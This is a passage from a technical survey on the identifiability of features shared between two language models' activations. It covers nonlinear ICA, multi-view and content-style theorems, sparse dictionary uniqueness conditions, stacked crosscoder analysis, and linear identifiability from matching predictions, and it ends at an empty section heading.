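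One way to resolve this ambiguity is to observe something else about each text, such as its genre. Suppose formality and technicality both have variance one in news, but formality has variance four in legal texts. The density in legal texts is then not constant around each ring, so the swirl that kept the coordinates independent in news makes them dependent in legal texts.

Hyvärinen and Morioka developed this idea for time series, where the auxiliary variable is the time segment, and Khemakhem and colleagues (2020) proved another result of this kind. The auxiliary variable can also be a class label or an environment index (*Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning*, 2022). *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) gives a general version, in which a classifier learns to distinguish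 real observation-label pairs from pairs with a randomly drawn label. With unlimited data, its hidden units recover each source up to a one-variable transformation. This requires that the label affect the sources strongly and in sufficiently different ways, and that the sources be independent given the label.

Genre labels are easy to get for text, but the independence condition is harder to meet, because medical content and dosage advice are presumably correlated even within a medical forum.

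### A second model as the extra information

The other way to identify the features is to use a second view. In *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem*, Gresele, Rubenstein and colleagues (2019) study two views of the same independent features, at least one of which is noisy. For example, model A might store formality exactly, while model B stores a noisy version of it. The noise can enter nonlinearly, but it must act on each feature separately. The functions f_A and f_B can differ and are otherwise arbitrary.

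Their proof uses a classifier again. It sees pairs of activations and has to decide whether both came from the same text. The best possible classifier computes

log p(h_A, h_B) − log p(h_A) − log p(h_B).

This quantity doesn't depend on f_A and f_B, because the stretching they cause appears in the joint density and in the separate densities and cancels. What remains is a sum with one term per feature, and each term contains only that feature's value in A and its value in B. Gresele and colleagues therefore restrict the classifier to sums of the same form,

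ψ_1(g_1(h_A), k_1(h_B)) + ψ_2(g_2(h_A), k_2(h_B)) + …,

where it learns all the functions. If g_1 and g_2 both mixed formality with technicality, rewriting the true sum in terms of them would generally produce cross terms, and the restricted form has no place for those.

The cross terms could still cancel by accident. The condition of sufficiently distinct views rules this out. With D features, the first and second derivatives of each feature's term with respect to its value in A form a vector of 2D numbers, which changes with B's activation. For every activation of A, there must be 2D activations of B whose vectors are linearly independent. This means B must respond to the features in enough different ways that no combination of cross terms is zero everywhere.

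Ordinary Gaussian noise fails the condition, because the second derivatives are constant when B stores s_i plus Gaussian noise of fixed variance. The resulting ambiguity is real, not just a gap in the proof. Suppose formality and technicality are Gaussian with equal variance and B's noise is equally strong for both. A fixed rotation of both codes still fits, as it did in the linear case. The swirl no longer fits, because it changes the distance between a text's code in A and its code in B, and the probability of the noise depends on that distance. The features themselves may be Gaussian if the noise is of a suitable kind.

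If the condition holds in both directions, the recovered components are also matched across the models, with component i from A independent of every component from B except component i. Analyzing the two models separately would not guarantee that their components came out in the same order. When both models are noisy, though, the method recovers each model's noisy version of a feature rather than the common value behind them.

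The noise is necessary. If both models stored exactly the same features and nothing else, h_B would be a function of h_A, and the logarithm above would be infinite for every real pair. More importantly, one could apply the swirl to the shared features and adjust f_A and f_B to compensate, so a perfect second copy of the features would add no information about what they are.

### Why the shared block is fixed but its coordinates are not

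With exact copies, one can still recover the shared features as a group. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, proved this for an image and an altered copy of it, for instance one with distorted colors. They call the part that stays the same content and the part that can change style. The two views share one mixing function, and the features can depend on each other in complicated ways. Content may even influence style. The theorem has three main assumptions:

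- The mixing function is smooth and has a smooth inverse.
- The features have a smooth joint density that is positive almost everywhere.
- Every style feature has some chance of changing between the views.

An encoder g maps each view to as many numbers between 0 and 1 as there are content features. Training minimizes the average squared distance between the two outputs, minus their entropy, a measure of how evenly the outputs fill the available space. At the minimum, the outputs agree on every pair. If g depended on style anywhere, its outputs would disagree on some pairs with the same content and different style, so g must depend on content alone. The entropy term keeps g from discarding any content, since a constant output would also agree on every pair. The result is an invertible function of the content block.

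This argument establishes block identifiability but not component identifiability, because it gives no reason to prefer one set of coordinates within the block. The best outputs fill the unit cube evenly, and a swirl confined to the inside of the cube leaves them evenly spread. If the same swirl is applied to both views' outputs, they still agree.

*Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues, 2023) brings the theorem closer to the case of two models. It allows a different mixing function and encoder for each view, and divides the features into three kinds: content, which is identical in both views; style, which appears in both but can differ; and features that are exclusive to one view and independent of everything else. Content is still identified only as a block, not feature by feature.

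In simulations, Daunhawer and colleagues used nonlinear regression to predict the true features from the learned block and measured the fraction of variance predicted (R²). When all features were independent and every style feature changed, the score was 0.99 for content and 0.00 for both style and exclusive features. When content influenced style and features within a block were correlated, content scored 0.95 and style 0.89. The high style score is consistent with the theorem because content itself predicts style in this case. In a test with pictures and captions, the caption's phrasing was exclusive to the text, but a classifier recovered it from the text encoder's output with 48–80% accuracy. Daunhawer and colleagues attribute this to phrasing being a discrete choice among five types, because the theorem covers only continuous features.

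With more than two models, overlaps between shared blocks can identify smaller groups of features. *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) considers views that each contain only some of the features. The data determine the block common to any chosen set of views, and also the overlap of two such blocks. If models A and B share medical content, formality and sarcasm, while A and C share medical content, formality and legal content, then medical content and formality form an identified block. A single feature is identifiable when it's the only one in some overlap. *Multimodal LLMs under Pairwise Modalities* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the views need not all be recorded together. Overlapping pairs can be enough if the views paired with a given view jointly respond to every direction of its shared block. This matters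 more for touch sensors and cameras than for language models, which can all be run on the same texts.

The exclusive features are harder to identify, as they were in the linear case. Yao and colleagues state that what is left of a block after removing the shared features is identifiable if it is independent of them. Independence is enough for a single exclusive feature, but two or more need a further condition to rule out mixing with the shared features s. For example, let a_1 and a_2 be independent Gaussians with equal variance that are also independent of s, and rotate them by an angle that depends on s. The rotated pair has the same distribution as the original for every value of s, so it is still independent of s, and f_A can absorb the rotation. But its coordinates are functions of s as well as of a_1 and a_2.

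### Separating features by which coordinates they affect

In 2026, Zheng and colleagues looked for such conditions in the pattern of which features affect which observed coordinates. They don't assume labels, independence or paired views. A feature affects a coordinate if the partial derivative of the coordinate with respect to the feature is nonzero somewhere. Given two groups of coordinates, the features then divide into those that affect both groups, only the first or only the second.

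To apply this to two models, one can join h_A and h_B into one vector, with A's coordinates as one group and B's as the other. The theorem then separates shared features from exclusive ones in both directions, and A's exclusive features from B's. It requires a positive density and an invertible mixing function. The researcher must also choose, among all the descriptions that fit, one with as few nonzero dependencies as possible. Finally, the mixing must be nonlinear enough that each coordinate's vectors of partial derivatives, taken at different texts, include as many linearly independent vectors as there are features affecting that coordinate.

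The second requirement excludes most linear models, whose derivatives are the same for every text. Without it, the sparser description can be wrong. In the previous section's example, h_A = (s + a, s − a) and h_B = (s + b, 2s), with seven dependencies in total. If we define a' = s + a, then h_A = (a', 2s − a'), and only six remain. Choosing this description would make a' A's exclusive feature, even though it contains s. So if the linear representation hypothesis is right, the theorem does little to rule out such mistakes.

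How finely the method divides the features depends on which features each coordinate responds to. If every coordinate of A responds to all of A's features, and the same is true of B, the method can separate only three groups: shared features, those exclusive to A and those exclusive to B. To isolate single features, different coordinates must respond to different sets of features. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) had already proved that single features can be isolated when each is the only feature common to some set of coordinates. Zheng and colleagues add two other kinds of pattern that suffice, including some in which nearly every feature affects nearly every coordinate.

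Their simulations had only three to five dimensions, but they also tested the penalty on dependencies in image models. With FactorVAE, a model designed to separate factors such as shape and color, the penalty raised a standard separation score on one dataset from 0.48 to 0.58. A penalty on the code itself, the kind that sparse autoencoders use, left the score at 0.48. But with a diffusion-based model on another dataset, penalizing dependencies lowered the score slightly, from 0.68 to 0.67.

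*Nonlinear multi-study sparse factor analysis* (Moran and Krishnan, 2026) uses a stricter pattern to compare gene activity across groups of patients. It assumes that every factor has at least two anchors, which are measured variables that respond only to that factor. The two anchors must also have the same steadily rising or falling response, up to a multiplier. Their correlations with every other variable are then proportional, so with unlimited data a researcher can find them in the correlation matrix. Under further conditions that exclude coincidences, the anchors determine the number of factors, the distribution of the factors up to one-variable transformations, and which genes respond to which factor.

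This doesn't yet settle which factors are shared, because a model that duplicates the shared factors, as in the opening section, fits equally well. Moran and Krishnan resolve this by defining a factor as shared if the same set of genes responds to it in every study. The samples needn't be paired, since every study measures the same genes.

For language models, that last point limits the method to models with a common ancestor, whose neurons correspond by position. Even in these models, a feature that kept its neurons but fired on different texts after fine-tuning would count as shared. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts at once, but this doesn't guarantee anchors. A neuron could still respond to two features on different texts, and such a neuron is not an anchor.

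### How well paired activations fit these assumptions

Some conditions are easy to meet, but it is less clear that the others hold. A researcher can run both models on the same texts, and the newer theorems don't require the models to store features in the same way. The block theorems also allow shared features to be correlated, which is a clear advantage over ICA for text.

| Assumption | Two language models | Can a researcher check it? |
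|---|---|---|
| Each activation determines all the features that produced it | Fails if a layer has more features than dimensions | Hardly, because nobody knows the true number of features |
| Shared features have exactly the same strength in both models, up to an invertible transformation | More plausible for a model and a lightly fine-tuned copy than for models trained separately | Partly, by measuring how closely the two encoders agree on new texts |
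| Strengths vary continuously and every combination can occur | Doubtful, since most features are exactly zero on most texts and some imply others | Partly, for properties with known labels |
| The researcher knows the size of the shared block | Not known in advance | Partly, by comparing encoders of different sizes |
| Noise affects each feature separately (Gresele and colleagues) | No obvious reason to expect it | Hardly, without already knowing the features |

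The second and last rows have conflicting requirements. Gresele and colleagues can recover individual features only because the two models' versions of them differ, while the block theorems count a feature as shared only if its versions match. If two models compute slightly different values of formality for each text, formality belongs to what Daunhawer and colleagues call style, and their theorem excludes it from the shared block. For models trained separately, this could be true of almost every feature. In practice, however, Daunhawer and colleagues found that encoders with spare capacity also encode features that the views share only approximately, so what counts as shared depends partly on the encoder's size.

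Exact zeros cause another difficulty. We can confine a swirl to texts where formality and technicality are both present by making it fade out before either reaches zero, and it still preserves independence. But if the two features rarely occur together, the swirl affects few texts, which is one reason to consider sparsity as a separate assumption.

A researcher can test whether the shared block is reproducible by training the encoders several times and checking that the block from each run predicts the others through nonlinear regression. A probe, a small model trained to predict a property from the block, may detect dosage advice there even if model B doesn't represent it, since medical content alone predicts much of it. Yao and colleagues give the same warning about R². A low score is more informative. If a strong probe finds dosage advice in A's full activations but not in the shared block,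 then at least part of what A represents about it lies outside that block.

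## Two models with more sparse features than dimensions

Most of the theorems so far exclude layers with more features than dimensions. Overcomplete ICA covers these layers but does not determine how strong each feature is on a given text, because independence describes how features vary across many texts. Sparsity can determine the strengths too, because it limits how many features are active on a single text and so can rule out one of two codes for the same activation.

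The earlier layer has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If at most one feature is active on any text, the activation (3, 3) must have the code (0, 0, 3). If two can be active, (3, 3, 0) is also possible, so the strengths are ambiguous again.

### Unique codes for a known dictionary

A code is k-sparse if at most k of its entries are nonzero. Suppose that every 2k columns of a dictionary D are linearly independent, and that two k-sparse codes, z and z', give the same activation. Then

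D(z − z') = 0.

Each code has at most k nonzero entries, so z − z' has at most 2k, and the left side is a weighted sum of at most 2k columns. Those columns are linearly independent, so the sum is zero only if every weight is zero, which means z = z'.

The converse also holds, as *Decoding by Linear Programming* points out. If some weighted sum of 2k columns is zero, moving half of its terms to the other side gives two k-sparse codes for the same activation. In the example, (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1), so the codes (3, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3) give the same activation.

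Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, call this requirement the spark condition. The spark of a matrix is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent, and the condition requires the spark to exceed 2k. A layer with n dimensions has at most n linearly independent directions, so a dictionary with 2k or more features can meet the condition only if n is at least 2k. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, show that almost every dictionary in that many dimensions meets it. The total number of features doesn't matter, so a layer with 1,000 dimensions could represent a million features and still give unique codes, as long as no text activates more than 500 of them. However, checking the condition for a particular dictionary is NP-hard, so no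 efficient general method is known.

### Allowing for noise

Real reconstructions are approximate, so linear independence is not enough to tell features apart. The directions (1, 0) and (0.995, 0.1) are linearly independent, but a strength of 1 along each gives activations only about 0.1 apart, so a reconstruction error of about 0.05 is enough to confuse them.

Mutual coherence measures this problem as the largest absolute cosine between any two directions in the dictionary, which is 0.995 here. If every direction has length one and the coherence μ satisfies (2k − 1)μ < 1, the spark condition holds. Suppose instead that a weighted sum of 2k directions were zero, and rescale it so that the largest weight is 1. The direction with that weight would then equal a weighted sum of the other 2k − 1, with weights of absolute value at most 1. Its inner product with that sum would be at most (2k − 1)μ,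 which is less than 1, but its inner product with itself is 1, so the two cannot be equal. A coherence of 0.1 therefore guarantees unique codes with up to 5 active features.

Coherence is easy to compute but gives a conservative guarantee. When features far outnumber the n dimensions, coherence can't fall much below 1/√n. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, the guarantee therefore covers only up to about 32 active features, whereas the spark condition allows up to 2,048. Shi and colleagues describe a similar gap between two ways of reading out features. The number of dimensions needed grows nearly with the square of the number of active features for a single linear readout, but nearly in proportion to it for sparse optimization.

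The restricted isometry property is a less cautious version. It requires that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every 2k-sparse z and some δ below 1, so that small groups of directions behave almost like perpendicular ones. Suppose two k-sparse codes both reconstruct an activation to within an error of ε. Their reconstructions are then at most 2ε apart, and the codes themselves at most 2ε/√(1 − δ) apart. For δ = 0.19 this is about 2.2ε, so a small error in the activation causes only a small error in the code.

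Verifying the property means checking every combination of directions. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) check only the combinations that occur in the data. They also prove that for some dictionaries, every encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different latents on a nonzero share of inputs. Two training runs could therefore learn the same directions but produce encoders that detect different features in the same text.

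### When the dictionary is unknown too

A researcher comparing language models doesn't know the feature directions in advance, so two explanations of the same data can differ in their dictionaries as well as their codes. The question is when all such explanations are the same up to the order and scale of the features.

Suppose at most two features are active on any text. When only the medical and formality features are active, the activations lie in the plane spanned by those features' directions. When only the medical and sarcasm features are active, the activations lie in another plane, which meets the first along the medical direction. If the data determine these planes, they also determine the feature directions, which lie where the planes intersect.

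Hillar and Sommer use a counting argument, which works for any k, to show that the data can determine the planes. With m features, there are C(m,k) ways to choose which k are active, and a rival dictionary of the same size has just as many. If k · C(m,k) texts activate the same k features, at least k of those texts must also share a combination in the rival dictionary. If the feature strengths vary enough across these k texts, their activations span the same space as the original k feature directions, so the rival's k directions must span that space too.

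This argument holds only if features occur in varied combinations. If dosage advice appears only alongside medical content, every plane that contains the dosage direction also contains the medical direction, so no intersection of planes isolates dosage. A different dictionary could tilt the dosage direction slightly toward the medical one, lower the medical feature's strengths to compensate, and fit just as well with just as few active features.

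Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, proved an early theorem of this kind. They require the spark condition and at least k + 1 texts for every combination of k features. They also assume that no other k + 1 activations lie in a k-dimensional space. Cohen and Gillis (2018), in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning*, accept that this last assumption is mild in practice but object that it "basically means that uniqueness is assumed from the start". Hillar and Sommer remove it and let the rival be any dictionary of the same size with k-sparse codes.

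Garfinkle and Hillar reduce the number of feature combinations that have to occur. It is enough that the observed combinations containing a given feature have no other feature in common, and that every feature appears in the same number of combinations. For example, if 900 features are arranged in a 30-by-30 grid and each text activates one full row or column, each feature is the only one shared by its row and column. The 60 rows and columns are then enough, though they are a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. The theorem also tolerates noise, and the error in the directions grows in proportion to the noise.

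The numbers of texts in these theorems are still very large:

| Result | Combinations that must occur | Texts that suffice | With 100 features, 5 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aharon and colleagues | All | (k + 1) · C(m,k) | 450 million |
| Hillar and Sommer, codes fixed in advance | All | k · C(m,k)² | 28 quadrillion |
| Hillar and Sommer, strengths drawn at random | All | (k + 1) · C(m,k) | 450 million |
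| Garfinkle and Hillar | As few as m | m(k − 1) · C(m,k) + m | 30 billion |

These are worst-case guarantees, and in small simulations Garfinkle and Hillar found that a small fraction of the guaranteed number of texts was nearly always enough. How the texts are distributed can matter more than how many there are. Cohen and Gillis construct nine activations in three dimensions, three in each plane spanned by a pair of features, that fit two different dictionaries exactly. This refutes an earlier theorem by Georgiev and colleagues. If the nine activations are instead split four, three and two among the planes, the dictionary is unique. Random feature strengths would almost never produce the ambiguous arrangement.

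A researcher will probably choose a dictionary of the wrong size, but Garfinkle and Hillar show that one that is slightly too large still contains most of the true directions. If each feature belongs to r of the observed combinations, each extra column reduces the number of true directions in the dictionary by at most r − 1. In the grid, r is 2, so a dictionary with 910 columns would contain at least 890 of the 900 directions. The size must still be limited, because a dictionary with one column per text reconstructs everything with a single active latent.

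A dictionary can be unique even if it fails the spark condition. In *Robust overcomplete matrix recovery for sparse sources using a generalized Hough transform*, Theis, Georgiev and Cichocki (2004) mixed four sources into three dimensions, with at most two active at a time. This fails the condition because four directions in three dimensions are always linearly dependent. But the 1,000 samples lay in six planes, one for each pair of sources, and the algorithm used these planes to recover all four directions closely. It still did so after they replaced 80% of the samples with outliers. The codes were also recoverable, since a sample has two 2-sparse codes only if it lies where two planes cross.

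### Finding the dictionary

A unique answer can still be hard to find. In *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) studied both when the answer is unique and how to find it, for a square dictionary with n features in n dimensions. They proved that if each feature is active on each text at random, independently of the others, a number of texts proportional to n log n makes the dictionary unique with high probability. Fewer texts are not enough when features are very rare, because some features would probably never appear.

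In their proof, they consider one feature across all texts instead of all features on one text. A mixture of two features is usually active on every text where either feature is active, so it is active on more texts than either feature alone. Among weighted sums of the coordinates, the true features are therefore active on the fewest texts.

Searching directly for the least active weighted sum is computationally hard, so their algorithm instead minimizes the sum of absolute values, which is a standard linear program. It provably recovers the dictionary if there are about n² log² n texts and each has at most about √n active features. For 1,000 dimensions, ignoring constant factors, that means about 48 million texts with at most about 32 active features each, although about 7,000 texts are enough to determine the dictionary. With somewhat more active features per text, algorithms of this type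 fail with high probability, even though the dictionary is still unique.

For dictionaries with no more features than dimensions, later work relaxes the requirements for uniqueness. Cohen and Gillis show that if a fixed share of each code is zero, even one as small as 10%, the number of texts need only grow in proportion to the number of features, provided the texts are well spread. *BLISS* (2026) reviews newer theorems that rely on the geometry of the codes, with the dictionary selected by minimizing a volume.

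Sparse autoencoders have no comparable guarantee of finding the true features. Their training objective has many local minima, and their encoders usually compute a code in one nearly linear step. Nelson and colleagues suggest that such an encoder may be too simple to compute the sparsest code even when the dictionary is known. So if two training runs disagree, the true features may still be unique, and perhaps neither run found them.

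### Stacking the activations of two models

None of these theorems mentions a second model, but a short derivation extends them to paired activations. It is an application of the published results and doesn't come from the papers themselves. Write the two activations on the same text as one long vector:

(h_A, h_B) = Dz, with z = (s, a, b).

The column for a shared feature contains its direction in A followed by its direction in B. If a feature is exclusive to one model, the other model's part of the column is filled with zeros. If at most k of all these features are active on any text, the proof for a single model still applies, with the only change being that the layer has as many dimensions as both models together.

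Suppose each model has three dimensions and they share four features, of which at most two are active on a text:

| Feature | Direction in A | Direction in B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| 4 | (1, 1, −1) | (1, −1, 1) |

With k = 2, the spark condition requires all four directions to be linearly independent, which is impossible in three dimensions. In A, features 1 and 2 at strength 1 give the activation (1, 1, 0), and so do features 3 and 4. In B, the first pair gives (1, 1, 0) and the second gives (1, −1, 2). Similarly, features 1 and 3 give the same activation as features 2 and 4 in B, (1, 0, 1), but the two pairs give different activations in A. The four stacked columns are linearly independent in their six dimensions, so the two models' activations together determine every 2-sparse code uniquely.

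Stacking works here because a dependency between stacked columns must hold in both models with the same weights. In A, feature 1 plus feature 2 equals feature 3 plus feature 4, while in B, feature 1 plus feature 3 equals feature 2 plus feature 4. If B's four directions were instead a fixed linear transformation of A's, every dependency in A would also hold in B, and the second model would add nothing. A lightly fine-tuned copy is probably close to that case. Its stacked columns may be only barely linearly independent, so a little noise would bring the ambiguity back. Similarly, in the nonlinear theory, an exact copy of the shared features gave no information about what they were.

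Stacking helps less with exclusive features. If all four features in the table were exclusive to A, their columns would have zeros in the lower half. The four columns would still lie in three dimensions and so be linearly dependent, and B's activations wouldn't help distinguish features 1 and 2 from features 3 and 4.

The second model can still help indirectly. If B's activations determine the shared strengths, subtracting the shared part from h_A leaves only what the exclusive features contribute. If at most q of these features are active at once, the code is unique when every 2q of their directions are linearly independent. With q = 1, three dimensions are enough for any number of exclusive features, as long as no two have directions along the same line. Exclusive features are therefore hard to determine mainly when several tend to be active together.

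For k = 2, failing the spark condition does not rule out recovery, as the experiment by Theis and colleagues showed. A's activations alone could determine the dictionary in the table and the codes of almost all texts, with exceptions such as (1, 1, 0). Stacking removes these exceptions. Failing the condition matters much more for k = 3, because any three linearly independent directions reproduce every activation in A with at most three active latents, so the sparsity limit rules out nothing. The six stacked dimensions can still satisfy the condition for shared features, but the limit still rules out nothing for features exclusive to A.

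The theorems about unknown dictionaries also apply to stacked activations. When their conditions hold, they settle all three questions from the opening section. They determine the individual features and their relative decoder norms, and each column matches a direction in A to a direction in B. If one half of a column is all zeros, the feature is exclusive to the other model.

All of this depends on three assumptions:

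- **One code for both models.** A shared feature must have the same strength in A and B on every text, up to a constant factor. Crosscoders, as *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes them, make the same assumption. If B computes formality slightly differently from A, the difference either needs a latent of its own or remains as error.
- **Exact reconstruction.** Small errors are tolerable if the stacked dictionary is far from having dependent columns. A feature that the dictionary misses entirely is a larger error, and it won't behave like random noise.
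- **Known sparsity.** Replacing every shared feature with two exclusive copies doubles the number of active entries, so a tight limit on k rules it out. But if texts activate at most 50 features and the researcher allows 100, the duplicated version is also acceptable unless the size of the dictionary is limited as well.

Stacking is unnecessary if each model satisfies the spark condition on its own. Hillar and Sommer's theorem then implies that separate analyses of the same texts recover the same codes up to order and scale, so a researcher can match latents by their strengths on those texts. Hillar and Sommer illustrated this by compressing 16 by 16 pixel image patches to half their size with a random matrix. A dictionary learned from the compressed patches looked like noise, but correlating its codes with the original patches recovered the striped edge detectors that sparse coding finds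 in uncompressed images. So directions in two models can look unrelated even when they represent the same features.

### Comparing directions instead of codes

Liang, Al Kontar and colleagues (2023) prove in *Personalized Dictionary Learning for Heterogeneous Datasets* that shared features can be separated from exclusive ones without paired data. They consider several datasets, for instance from different people's phones. Each dataset has its own dictionary, containing global directions that appear in all the dictionaries and local ones that don't. The datasets have no inputs in common, so codes can't be compared across them, and a global feature is one with the same direction in every dictionary.

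They assume that directions within each true dictionary have low coherence and that the local directions are sufficiently dispersed. The second assumption means that no unit vector lies within a distance β of some local direction in every dataset, ignoring signs. If such a vector existed, one could just as well count those nearly equal local directions as a global one.

Their algorithm first learns a separate dictionary for each dataset. It then arranges the dictionaries in layers, links every direction in one layer to every direction in the next, and weights each link by the distance between the two directions. The shortest path through all the layers picks one direction from each dictionary, and the average of these becomes the first global direction. The algorithm removes the chosen directions and repeats the search until it has the required number of global directions. The remaining directions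 are local.

The theorem guarantees a correct separation if four times the sum of the initial dictionaries' errors does not exceed β or a similar bound that depends on coherence. With two datasets and β = 0.4, this allows an average error of at most 0.05 per dictionary. The resulting global directions are at least as accurate as the initial dictionaries are on average. Later rounds of refinement can make up for weak datasets. One simulation used ten datasets, each with three global and three local directions. Three of the datasets were too weak to recover the global directions from separately, but the joint method recovered them almost exactly for all ten.

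For language models, the main restriction is that both models must use the same coordinates, which again requires a common ancestor. Comparing directions can also give a different result from stacking for the same feature. Suppose fine-tuning doesn't change the direction for medical content but makes it active on different texts. Comparing directions counts the feature as shared, but stacking can't represent it as one feature because it uses a single code for both models. If fine-tuning instead rotates the direction without changing how strongly the feature is active on each text, stacking counts it as shared, while comparing directions finds a local feature in each model.

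The researcher also has to supply the number of global directions. If the true number is 30 and the researcher asks for 40, the algorithm will return 40, including ten pairs of local directions that happened to be closest. The guarantee assumes that the dictionaries are already nearly correct, and producing such dictionaries is the harder part of the problem.

### Data that no sparse recipe generated

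The theorems about dictionaries assume that a limited number of features produced each activation. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) drops that assumption and asks what the best dictionary looks like for any data. He uses the standard objective for sparse autoencoders, with nonnegative strengths and directions of length one. He also assumes that the code for each text is optimal, ignoring the limits of particular encoders.

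At an optimum, no small change to the codes can reduce the objective, and this constrains how any two latents can relate. Latent 2's relative deviation on a text is its strength there divided by its average over all texts, minus 1. The negative of the cosine between the two latents' directions must lie between the smallest and largest relative deviations on texts where latent 1 is off. If the latents are independent and sparse, latent 2 is off on some of these texts (a deviation of −1) and more than twice its average on others (a deviation above 1), so any angle is allowed.

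Suppose again that dosage advice occurs only in medical texts. Whenever the latent for medical content is off, the latent for dosage is off too, so the only number in the list is −1. The cosine must then be 1, so both latents have the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore never contains separate latents for medical content and dosage advice, however different their true directions are.

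This happens because of the sparsity penalty. If the two directions are perpendicular and a text has both features at strength 1, two separate latents incur a penalty of 2, while one latent pointing halfway between them reconstructs the activation with a penalty of 1.41. The optimal dictionary therefore replaces the pair with latents for "medical text with dosage advice" and "medical text without it", which are never active together. Researchers had already observed such behavior in sparse autoencoders and called it feature splitting or absorption. Dorrell shows that it follows from the objective, so it is not evidence that the network lacks a general feature for medical content.

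Dosage advice also violated the uniqueness condition above because it never occurs without medical content, so the data did not determine its direction. The penalty used here does determine a solution, but that solution differs from the features that generated the data. The dictionary could therefore be statistically identifiable without being structurally identifiable.

The number of latents also depends partly on the objective. If a text activates two perpendicular latents with strengths 3 and 4, replacing them with one latent in the direction of their sum would reduce the penalty from 7 to 5. With enough latents, some optimal dictionary always uses at most one per text, so wider dictionaries keep dividing the data more finely. When the penalty is small, the optimal dictionary also splits a single quantity into two latents with opposite directions if the quantity varies along one line and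 is above its minimum on more than half of all texts.

Dorrell tested the condition on a sparse autoencoder trained on the eighth layer of GPT-2 small, an early language model. None of about 14 million pairs of latents violated it on the web text used for training, but some did on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, a latent for French loan words, which is rarely active in English, was active on French text whenever a latent for "as" or "like" was. The result suggests that real autoencoders come close enough to the optimum for the theory to be relevant. However, the condition is necessary but not sufficient, so meeting it doesn't show that a latent corresponds to a feature of the network.

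The same result has a consequence for stacked activations that Dorrell doesn't discuss. Suppose both models represent medical content, but only the fine-tuned model B represents dosage advice. Suppose also that each direction has length one within its model, and that B's two directions are perpendicular. The true columns are (d_A, d_B) for medical content and (0, e_B) for dosage advice. On a text with both at strength 1, the penalty is 1.41 for the first column and 1 for the second, or 2.41 in total. With a single column in the direction (d_A, d_B + e_B), the penalty is 1.73.

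The optimal dictionary therefore contains one latent for medical texts with dosage advice and another for medical texts without it, and both have a decoder in each model. Their relative decoder norms are about 1.41 and 1. No latent has a decoder close to zero in A, which is what a researcher would look for to find features exclusive to B.

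## Two language models that make the same predictions

The theorems so far put conditions on features, which nobody can observe directly. A researcher can also start from predictions, which are observable. Suppose each possible next word has the same probability under two language models, whatever text comes before it. How much can the models' activations differ?

### From equal predictions to a linear map

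Language models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model stores a vector w(y) for each token y, and its last layer turns the text x into a final activation h(x). The probability of token y is

p(y | x) = exp(h(x) · w(y)) / Z(x),

where the dot is the inner product and Z(x) is the sum of the numerators for all tokens. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two such models make equal predictions, their final activations differ only by an invertible linear map, provided that the token vectors are varied enough. The formula covers GPT-2, GPT-3 and many image classifiers.

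The proof compares each token y with a reference token y_0. Z(x) cancels from the ratio of their probabilities, so

log p(y | x) − log p(y_0 | x) = h(x) · (w(y) − w(y_0)).

The left side is the log-odds of y against y_0. It has the same value in models A and B because their predictions are equal, so the right sides must be equal too:

h_A(x) · (w_A(y) − w_A(y_0)) = h_B(x) · (w_B(y) − w_B(y_0)).

Every token gives one equation of this kind. If the final activations have M dimensions, choose M tokens besides y_0 and put their difference vectors side by side in a matrix, L_A for model A and L_B for model B. The M equations become

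L_Aᵀ h_A(x) = L_Bᵀ h_B(x).

If both matrices are invertible, then

h_B(x) = C h_A(x), with C = (L_Bᵀ)⁻¹ L_Aᵀ.

C depends only on token vectors, so it is the same for every text.

The diversity condition requires the matrices to be invertible. This takes at least M + 1 tokens, and GPT-2 has far more than enough, with about 50,000 tokens and at most a couple of thousand dimensions. Roeder and colleagues consider the condition mild because randomly initialized token vectors satisfy it with probability one.

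A case with two dimensions and three tokens is small enough to solve by hand:

| Token | Vector in A | Vector in B |
|---|---|---|
| "the" | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| "cat" | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| "dog" | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

In A, the log-odds of "cat" against "the" are the first coordinate of the activation, and those of "dog" are the second. In B, the log-odds of "cat" are the sum of the two coordinates, and those of "dog" are still the second. A text with activation (3, 1) in A must have activation (2, 1) in B, because only that point gives the same log-odds of 3 and 1.

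The converse also holds. For any invertible matrix C, multiplying all final activations by C and all token vectors by the inverse of Cᵀ leaves every prediction unchanged. Equal predictions therefore determine the final activations only up to an invertible linear map, the largest ambiguity in the opening section's table.

This rules out final-layer features that are exclusive to one model. If a dictionary D reconstructs A's activations as Dz, then CD reconstructs B's with the same code z, so every feature of A also has a direction in B. But the result gives no reason to prefer D to any other dictionary for A, and stacking the two models' activations doesn't provide one when a linear map connects them.

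Relative decoder norms can be misleading even when two models make the same predictions. Suppose B is a copy of A, except that the first coordinate of every final activation is ten times as large and the first entry of every token vector is a tenth as large. The predictions are the same, but a feature along the first axis has a relative decoder norm of 10, while one along the second axis has a relative decoder norm of 1. If the factor were 1,000 instead of ten, a researcher who relies on decoder norms would label the first feature exclusive to B. Rescaling each model's activations by a single number wouldn't help, because only the first coordinate is stretched.

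### Dimensions that the predictions ignore

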